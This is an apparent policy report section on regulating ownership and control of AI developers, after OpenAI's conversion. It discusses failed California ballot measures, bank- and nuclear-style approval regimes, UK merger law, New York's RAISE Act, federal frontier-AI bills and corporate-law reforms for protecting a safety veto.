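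Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)* describes the first version, which would have created a board to oversee research charities with more than $1 billion in assets and allowed it to reverse any conversion since the start of 2024. Johnson (2026) also reported that one proposed measure included a power to revoke conversions.

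That power is missing from the amended text of 5 January. *California Charitable Fraud Prevention Act* (Ramarao, 2026) proposed instead to supervise converted charities and their companies permanently. Five elected state officials would appoint a seven-member board, mainly from a list drawn up by experts. The board would decide what a promise such as "benefit humanity" requires in practice and certify each year that the organisation was keeping it. Agreements with the attorney general would have the force of a statute, with penalties of up to $5 million for each breach. A nonprofit would need a judge's approval to give up control of its company.

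The measure's rules on directors would have required major changes to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. At least three-quarters of the nonprofit's directors would have had to be independent, and nobody who had served on the company's board in the past three years would have counted as independent. Only Kolter and Christiano sat solely on the nonprofit's board in late 2026, so to keep that board's eleven seats, OpenAI would have had to find at least seven new independent directors. Ramarao included an exception that seems to let one director serve on both boards, but it could never apply, because only an independent director could use it and the definition of independence excludes anyone on the company's board.

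Ramarao also proposed letting far more people sue than existing law allows, including any California resident, past donor or employee, and "any person who would benefit" from the organisation keeping its promises. Because OpenAI's promise is to all of humanity, that last category would seem to include everyone. Successful plaintiffs would keep between 25% and 50% of the penalties, though they could not sue while the board or the attorney general was actively pursuing the same violation. Letting so many people sue would have ended the arguments about standing that took up so much of Musk's case, but the share of penalties would also have encouraged people to sue for the money.

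The proposal would also have required OpenAI to get the board's approval before developing or releasing significantly more capable systems, and the board could normally have taken up to 90 days to decide. This could have slowed OpenAI a great deal. That might be good for safety, but the rule would not have applied to Anthropic, Google or Meta.

At least one provision could have made OpenAI less safe. Section 26 requires a nonprofit to give the oversight board 60 days' notice before "exercising or waiving any veto, consent, or approval right" over its company. Read literally, the section would require that notice before the Safety and Security Committee could halt a model's release, even in an emergency. The oversight board could issue its own emergency order, but the order would expire after ten days unless a judge extended it at the board's request.

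The California Legislative Analyst's Office estimated in *A.G. File No. 2025-032* (2026) that the measure would cost the state between millions and tens of millions of dollars a year, and possibly more than $100 million. Fees and penalties would cover most of this. The office also said it was unclear whether the state and federal constitutions would allow all of the measure's provisions.

The state cleared the measure for circulation on 4 February, and Ramarao had 180 days to collect 546,651 signatures, according to the California Secretary of State. She did not collect enough, and Hackeling (2026) notified county officials on 14 August that the petition had failed, in *County Clerk/Registrar of Voters (CC/ROV) Memorandum #26212*.

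### Two measures on AI companies generally

Alexander Oldham, a Californian with no experience of political campaigns, filed two broader measures. Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)* describes one that would have required AI companies organised as PBCs or nonprofits to prove their public benefit, help workers displaced by AI, and get a commission's approval before substantially expanding their systems' capabilities. Because a Delaware PBC can easily drop its status, the measure would have rewarded companies for abandoning their public commitments.

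Oldham's other measure avoided this problem by covering AI companies more generally. According to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*, a state commission would have registered them, licensed new capabilities and carried out audits.

Oldham withdrew the first measure on 26 February 2026, and the second did not reach the ballot either. *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure from OpenAI*, an entry on the news aggregator Briefly, blames the company in its headline. But according to the same entry, Oldham told Politico that he had only wanted to raise awareness and had never intended a serious campaign, so the measures might well have failed without any pressure.

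### What would carry over from hospitals

A consent rule would have been most useful in 2019, before OpenAI's nonprofit moved its staff and intellectual property to the for-profit arm. The legislature could write such a rule fairly easily by extending section 5914, which already covers charities formed in other states, to large research charities. Unlike Papan's ban, a consent rule would allow a sound deal to go ahead.

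The rule would be harder to apply to price. Officials can value a hospital from its buildings, patients and years of accounts, and hospitals are sold often enough for them to compare prices. OpenAI's valuation more than tripled in the year before its recapitalisation, so an appraisal made at the start of a 90-day review could have been badly out of date by the end. Officials can deal with some of this uncertainty by making the company pay the charity in shares, as they did with Blue Cross, so that the charity benefits if the business turns out to be worth more. OpenAI's nonprofit was also paid mostly in shares.

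The public is also much harder to consult about OpenAI than about a hospital. People who live near a hospital know whether they need its emergency department. An attorney general can require the buyer to keep it open for a set number of years, and anyone can see whether the buyer complies. OpenAI's beneficiaries live all over the world, and most have no vote in California. A public meeting in San Francisco would still raise objections that private negotiations might miss, but the people attending would tend to care about local jobs and California's charities. A study of the deal's impact would have to consider risks that experts disagree widely about.

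The biggest difference between hospital and AI conversions is control. When a charity sells a hospital, the new owner still needs a state licence and must follow the same medical rules, so officials can concentrate on the price and on local services. AI developers need no comparable licence. If the state accepted a fair price and let the charity give up control, as it did with Blue Cross, the charity might have billions of dollars for good causes but no influence over whether its former laboratory released a dangerous model. The attorneys general avoided that result in 2025 by making OpenAI's nonprofit keep some control. A consent rule for AI charities would need to make the charity's control an explicit part of the test, because a reviewer using the unchanged hospital test could approve a deal that gave the charity a fair price but no control.

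### Is it fair to single out one company?

The complaint that these proposals targeted OpenAI is accurate. Papan's conditions closely matched the company's history, and Ramarao's first version would have applied retroactively to its recapitalisation. California's constitution forbids special laws where a general one would do, though judges give legislators considerable freedom to define categories, even ones with few members. Reversing a completed deal is harder to defend, because investors and employees had relied on two attorneys general not objecting to it. Ramarao evidently saw the legal risk, since her amended text provides that the rest of the law would survive if a court refused to apply it to past conversions.

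OpenAI, however, chose to be a charity. OpenAI (2025) told Bonta that its founders had believed a public charity would be "the most effective vehicle" for their mission. Its competitors did not collect tax-exempt donations on that basis, so it is reasonable to hold OpenAI to stricter rules on what happens to its assets. This does not justify stricter rules on its models, because a dangerous model is equally dangerous whether or not its developer was once a charity. Ramarao's approval process would have held back one developer while its competitors carried on.

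Opponents can also argue that such laws would drive OpenAI out of California. The Legislative Analyst's Office said companies might change their operations in response, which could affect tax revenue, but it called this uncertain. California Attorney General Rob Bonta listed OpenAI's commitment to stay in the state among the concessions he had won.

Ramarao proposed a "recapture fee" to prevent companies from leaving California. A company that cut its ties to the state without another approved way of complying would owe at least the value of the nonprofit's shares and control, which for OpenAI would have been roughly $190 billion or more in 2026. Moving OpenAI's headquarters to Texas would not alone have triggered the fee, because under the measure a company keeps its ties to California if it has 100 employees there or $10 million a year in sales to Californians. OpenAI would almost certainly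 have kept selling ChatGPT in the state, so it would have remained under the board's supervision.

The larger risk is that future founders will avoid organizing as charities. A strict law on conversions gives them a reason to start an ordinary company, which can change its structure without asking an attorney general. Anthropic and xAI started as companies, so neither Papan's ban nor Ramarao's measure would have applied to them.

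## Proposals for a regulator to approve changes of ownership and control

California's proposals applied only to organisations that had been charities. Banks and nuclear operators need a regulator's approval for new owners because of what they do, whatever their legal form. No American or British law yet gives an official the power to approve new owners of AI developers, and the AI bills before Congress in December 2026 mostly regulate models instead.

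### Who may own a bank

In the United States, anyone who wants to take control of an insured bank must give its federal regulator 60 days' written notice under the Change in Bank Control Act of 1978. Control means the power to direct the bank's management or policies, or to vote at least 25% of any class of its voting shares. Regulators often presume control at 10%, but the buyer can try to prove otherwise. People who act together count as one buyer. If OpenAI Group were a bank and Microsoft's 27% carried ordinary votes, Microsoft would have needed the regulator's clearance.

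The regulator can reject a deal if the buyer's finances might endanger the bank, or if the competence, experience or integrity of the buyer or the new managers makes the deal bad for depositors or the public. It can also reject a deal if it would harm competition or if information is missing. It can extend the 60-day review to about 180 days in total, but if it hasn't objected by the deadline, the buyer may go ahead. A rejected buyer gets written reasons and can ask for a hearing, then appeal to a court.

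Outright refusals are rare because buyers who expect one usually withdraw. In 2006 the retailer Home Depot gave notice that it wanted to buy EnerBank, a small Utah bank that made home improvement loans. The regulator suspended decisions on such purchases by commercial companies, and Home Depot withdrew in January 2008. So the statutory deadline was less firm in practice than it appears.

Companies that want to control a bank usually need the Federal Reserve's approval under a second statute, which also takes account of business ties. Under a 2020 rule, the Federal Reserve presumes that a company with 10% of a bank's votes controls it if their dealings make up at least 5% of the bank's yearly revenue or expenses. A similar test would suit AI developers, whose largest expense is often computing power bought from an investor. But it would not presume that Amazon or Google controls Anthropic,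 because their shares carry no ordinary votes.

### Who may run a nuclear reactor

Under the Atomic Energy Act, the holder of a reactor licence needs the written consent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to transfer it, directly or indirectly. Selling the company that owns the licence holder counts as an indirect transfer. Moving a licence to another company in the same group also needs consent, so a similar rule for AI would have covered OpenAI's 2019 transfer to its own subsidiary.

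The new operator must show that it has the technical skill to run the plant and enough money to do so safely. It usually has to estimate its operating costs for five years and show that it can pay to dismantle the reactor. The Act also bars foreign-controlled companies from holding most reactor licences, although Congress relaxed this for some allied countries in 2024. In 2013 the NRC confirmed that the bar prevented a company owned by EDF, the French state utility, from getting a licence for a new reactor in Maryland.

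The NRC has no statutory deadline for deciding on a transfer. It took about nine months to approve the separation of Exelon's reactors into a new listed company, Constellation, in 2021. A transfer can't go ahead until the NRC approves it, whereas the buyer of a bank can proceed if the regulator doesn't respond.

People whose interests may be affected by a reactor's transfer, such as those living nearby, can ask for a hearing. No equivalent right exists when control of an AI company changes. But the NRC can approve a transfer before deciding whether to hold a hearing. In 2019 its staff approved the transfer of the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts before the commissioners had ruled on the state's request for one. Massachusetts sued, and settled with the new owner the following year.

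The NRC can also attach conditions that bind the new owner. When AmerGen, a company half-owned by British Energy, took over a reactor at Three Mile Island in 1999, the NRC barred it from making material changes to who decided "safety issues" under its founding agreement without the NRC's written consent. This is the closest precedent for protecting a safety committee at an AI company, since it let a regulator control a company's internal rules without choosing its directors.

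Both systems depend on existing safety rules. Bank examiners know how much capital a bank needs, and NRC staff know what a competent reactor operator does. An official reviewing the sale of an AI developer could check the buyer's finances, record and conflicts of interest in much the same way. The official would find it much harder to judge whether the buyer would run the developer safely, because experts don't agree on what safe development requires.

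### Britain's two powers over mergers

British ministers can intervene in a merger on a few public-interest grounds under the Enterprise Act 2002. These cover the media, the stability of the financial system and the country's ability to deal with public health emergencies, but not AI safety or a company's mission.

Ministers can add a ground if Parliament approves. In October 2008 they added financial stability so that Lloyds TSB could rescue another bank, HBOS, and then cleared the deal although competition officials had warned that it would harm customers. They could add AI safety in the same way, but they could generally still review only mergers that met the usual tests of influence and size. A new ground would not have let them review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI once the Competition and Markets Authority had found that no new merger had taken place.

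The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires a buyer to notify the government before its shares or votes in certain businesses pass 25%, 50% or 75%, and a deal that closes without approval is void. The requirement covers 17 sectors, including AI, but the original regulations counted only AI used to identify or track things, for advanced robotics or for cyber security. Someone buying the maker of a general-purpose chatbot might therefore not have to notify the government, depending on what else the company does.

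Officials have 30 working days to clear a deal or start a full review, which can take another 75 working days, or longer if the buyer agrees. Ministers can also call in deals that nobody had to report, including purchases or licences of technology. In July 2022 they stopped a Chinese company from licensing vision-sensing technology from the University of Manchester.

The Act doesn't define national security, so ministers could probably object that a buyer might let a model's cyberattack capabilities spread. They would find it much harder to object that a buyer planned to spend less on safety research or ignore a promise to benefit humanity. If the existing owners changed the company's rules, ministers would normally have no acquisition to review.

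### What the new state laws say about owners

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, comes closest to regulating ownership. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop or run a frontier model (one of the most advanced models) in the state without filing a disclosure statement. A private developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. A listed developer, or one with a listed parent, only has to name owners of 50% or more.

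OpenAI Group is still private, so it would have to name both Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation. If it listed its shares, it could leave both out. The public would lose little information, because securities law would still require it to disclose its large shareholders. The bigger gap is that the section covers ownership, but control of these companies often has another source. Anthropic's founders and its trust both have far more control than ownership, and the section doesn't define "interest" clearly enough to tell whether either holds one.

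Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information becomes materially out of date. A transfer like OpenAI's in 2019 would probably require a new statement, but a non-exclusive licence like the one Inflection gave Microsoft probably would not, because Inflection still owned its models. The section doesn't require notice before a transfer or let the state refuse one. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

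The RAISE Act creates an office within New York's Department of Financial Services that could ask developers for more information. The statement must include whatever the office requires, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the office can also make rules, so it could probably ask who elects a developer's directors and whether a safety committee can stop a release. The department already approves new controlling owners of state-chartered banks and licensed cryptocurrency businesses. Its officials know how such reviews work, but the legislature would have to give them the power to review changes of control at AI developers.

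California's SB 53 regulates safety practices but not ownership or control. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the internal governance practices that will implement it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York requires an identical framework. A company whose framework described its safety committee's veto would therefore have to explain removing the veto, but could do so up to 30 days afterwards.

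AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups Illinois's SB 315 with the other two as a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor might criticise a company for weakening its safety committee, but an audit checks compliance and doesn't give the state power over who owns the company.

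### The federal bills

In July 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a similar register of owners in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill uses almost the same ownership thresholds as New York, but would require developers to update their statements by the date of any transfer of a frontier model. The fine would be ten times higher, at $10,000 a day. The Commerce Department couldn't reject an owner under the bill, but a post on the forum LessWrong, *Congress moves at tech pace*, welcomed the register because the department would at least know who owns the developers.

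The July bill could affect a company's governance less directly. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to assess their safety frameworks and governance at least every six months. The assessors would see unredacted records and report to the government and the company at the same time. If they thought a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 90 days at a time. These powers would let the government suspend a dangerous model after a bad change of control, but not block the change itself.

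Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version with two other proposals from the first week of December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, let the Commerce Secretary block releases, and let officials limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow.

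Schiff's bill and the SAFE draft regulate models and safety practice, and Hashim and colleagues' account of them mentions no power to approve a developer's owners. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, fines and emergency orders, but likewise includes nothing on ownership. There is a reasonable argument for leaving ownership out, since it matters less who owns a company if officials can test every powerful model and stop the dangerous ones. But evaluators can miss things, and owners and directors influence many everyday decisions about research and security that no release test covers.

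None of the three bills overrides stronger state laws, so New York could keep its ownership disclosures and add to them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new transparency and auditing duties. The Institute for Law & AI had criticised an earlier draft partly because it overrode too much state law.

Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page shows the July version still in committee. The sponsors may have a better chance in the new Congress. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Their 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate, and they have too few seats in either chamber to override a presidential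 veto.

### Changing corporate law itself

Other reformers would change the company's legal form to protect its public purpose, so that a regulator would not have to approve each deal.

The most direct change would let more people enforce a PBC's purpose, as Poornima Ramarao's failed ballot measure would have done for converted charities. The British Parliament gave this job to the Regulator of Community Interest Companies when it created that type of company in 2004. The regulator can sue in a company's name and appoint or remove its directors. An American legislature could give an attorney general similar powers over PBCs.

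But letting more plaintiffs sue would achieve little under Delaware's lenient test, and a stricter test would be hard to apply to purposes as vague as benefiting humanity. Competitors would also try to sue, as Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests.

A second reform would make a company's purpose very hard to change. Delaware already lets a company require, for example, 90% of votes to amend a clause, and removing that requirement then takes the same 90%. Lawmakers could require AI developers to adopt such a rule. In Germany, Anne Sanders, Barbara Dauner-Lieb and other law professors have gone further since 2020, proposing a draft law for companies with permanently locked assets. The owners of these companies could run the business but never take its profits or accumulated wealth for themselves.

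A permanent lock would suit a family firm better than an AI developer that needs hundreds of billions of dollars from investors. It can also preserve a mistake. If OpenAI's founders had made their 2015 open-source promise unconditional and permanent, the company might now have to publish models that could help people carry out cyberattacks.

Christopher Stone, a law professor at the University of Southern California, proposed public directors for large companies in *Where the Law Ends* (1975). Congress had already done something similar in 1962, when it created Comsat, a private satellite company, and let the president appoint three of its fifteen directors. Public directors would hear about a structural change early, because the board normally has to propose it. But the other directors can outvote them or tell them very little. The directors the government appointed to the Union Pacific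 railway in the 1860s failed to prevent the Crédit Mobilier fraud, in which insiders overcharged the railway for building its line.

A government could instead hold a golden share, which is a special share that lets it veto specified decisions. The US government obtained one in 2025 when Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel. It can block the company from moving its headquarters, cutting promised investment or closing certain plants. In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that the commerce secretary had threatened to use the share to stop US Steel from ending work at a plant in Illinois, and the company reversed its decision. The share clearly gave the government some influence, but the government used it to protect jobs in a politically sensitive industry, and a government could easily use a golden share in an AI company for similar purposes.

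Under OpenAI's proposal, the government would receive 5% of AI companies' shares, which would bring it money but very little control. The shares would also give officials a financial reason to let those companies grow, even though the same officials might have to decide whether to halt a profitable model.

The largest change would be a federal charter. Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act of 2018 would have required one for every company with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue. Directors would have to consider workers, customers and communities as well as shareholders, and employees would elect at least 40% of the board. A company couldn't drop these duties by amending its certificate of incorporation. A federal office could revoke the charter of a company that repeatedly and seriously broke the law.

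Congress could apply Warren's proposal only to the largest AI developers. However, its duty to consider everyone's interests is about as vague as the existing PBC duty, so it would not clearly stop a board from weakening its safety rules. Revoking a company's charter is also so drastic that officials would hesitate to do it for anything short of a disaster, though an administration might use the threat to pressure a company in a dispute.

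### A vote to remove a safety veto

A listed Delaware PBC could have a certificate that requires a safety committee to approve every major model before its release. The board could propose deleting that clause, and owners with 60% of the votes could agree, without anyone buying or selling a share.

Existing law would give the public a few weeks' warning of a change but would not require any official to approve it. A listed company has to file its proposal with the SEC before shareholders vote. If a controlling group approves the change in writing without a meeting, the company generally has to inform the other shareholders at least 20 days before the change takes effect. Shareholders with $2 million of stock could sue under Delaware's lenient test.

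The proposals would add the following:

| Proposal | Would an official get advance notice? | Could anyone refuse? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank-style approval of owners | No, because nobody gains shares | No, unless an earlier approval required the veto | Officials choose owners they like |
| Nuclear-style licence that protects the veto | Yes | Yes, the regulator | Delay, and pressure through the licence |
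| UK security screening | No | No | Officials miss changes made by existing owners |
| Ownership register (RAISE, July FRONTIER Act) | Only if the regulator asks about governance | No | Paperwork with little effect |
| Approval of each model (MONITOR Act) | Not of the vote | The next release, but not the vote | Political pressure over releases |
| Attorney general can enforce the purpose | Not automatically | A judge might | Vague test, partisan lawsuits |
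| Locked purpose | No | A minority of owners, if the lock covers the veto | Mistakes last |
| Public directors | Yes, as board members | Only if they have enough votes | Patronage |
| Government veto share | Yes, if it covers this change | Yes, the government | Bargaining over unrelated aims |
| Federal charter | Only if the charter says so | Only if the charter says so | Threats to revoke it |

Bank-style approval works poorly in this case because it applies when someone new gains control, and this company's existing owners made the change. It would work better against a takeover, such as a competitor buying a controlling stake to abolish the committee.

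The approach used in nuclear regulation fits best. A regulator could make the safety veto a condition of the developer's licence, as the NRC did with AmerGen's rules on safety decisions. The company would then need the regulator's consent to remove the veto, even if every shareholder wanted it gone. This would require a licensing system. The MONITOR Act would create a licence for AI models, and Congress could add a short clause requiring developers to keep the safety governance described in their licence applications.

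A lock with a 90% threshold would also stop this vote, at almost no cost to the state. But it would not work if owners with 95% of the votes wanted the change, or if the founders had never written a veto into the certificate. Only a regulator could require a safety committee at a company whose owners had never wanted one.

### Political control

Any official who can refuse a change of owner can also demand something in return for approving it. The demand might be for a safety commitment, but it could also be for jobs in a marginal district or access to a model for surveillance. If the US government had been able to block Anthropic's stock market listing, it could have asked the company to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons first. A golden share would be the riskiest form of this power, because its holder usually doesn't have to give reasons or meet a legal test.

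A regulator's independence also depends on how its office is designed. The July FRONTIER Act would give most of its powers to a new under secretary appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another post on LessWrong, points out that the department's other under secretaries need Senate confirmation. The NRC is better insulated from political control, with five commissioners who serve staggered terms and no more than three from one party. But this structure does not guarantee independence, since President Trump dismissed one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in 2025 without giving a cause.

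Congress could reduce the danger by copying the bank statute's fixed grounds, written reasons and right to go to court. It could also limit the power to changes that weaken a developer's existing safeguards, so that officials had no say over an ordinary sale of shares. This narrower power would leave some bad owners in place, but it would be much harder to turn into general control of a company. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's existing approach to releases, which suggests that officials already have political influence without the limits a statute would set.

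### Moving abroad

Whether a developer could avoid a rule by moving depends on what the rule applies to. Corporate law applies based on where a company is incorporated. A company can usually change that with a vote of its board and owners, without moving its operations, as SpaceX did when it moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas. If Delaware alone required a locked purpose, the founders of a new AI company could incorporate elsewhere. An existing company could leave too, unless the lock required the same 90% vote for a merger or a move to another state.

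New York's rule applies to any large developer that develops or runs a frontier model even partly in the state. A developer that reincorporated in Nevada or Singapore would still be covered if it kept serving New Yorkers. A federal rule on the same basis would be even harder to avoid, because few developers would give up the American market. Developers could move some research abroad, but they would need chips, power and staff there, and the United States already restricts exports of the most advanced chips.

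The more realistic danger is that a strict rule would lead founders to start companies in other countries. A founder with ten employees can move easily, and investors might prefer a country where they could later sell the company without permission. Congress could limit this risk by exempting small developers. The July FRONTIER Act's register, for example, covers only companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years. But a start-up's founders could then settle its share structure and voting rights while it was still exempt, before any regulator could review them.
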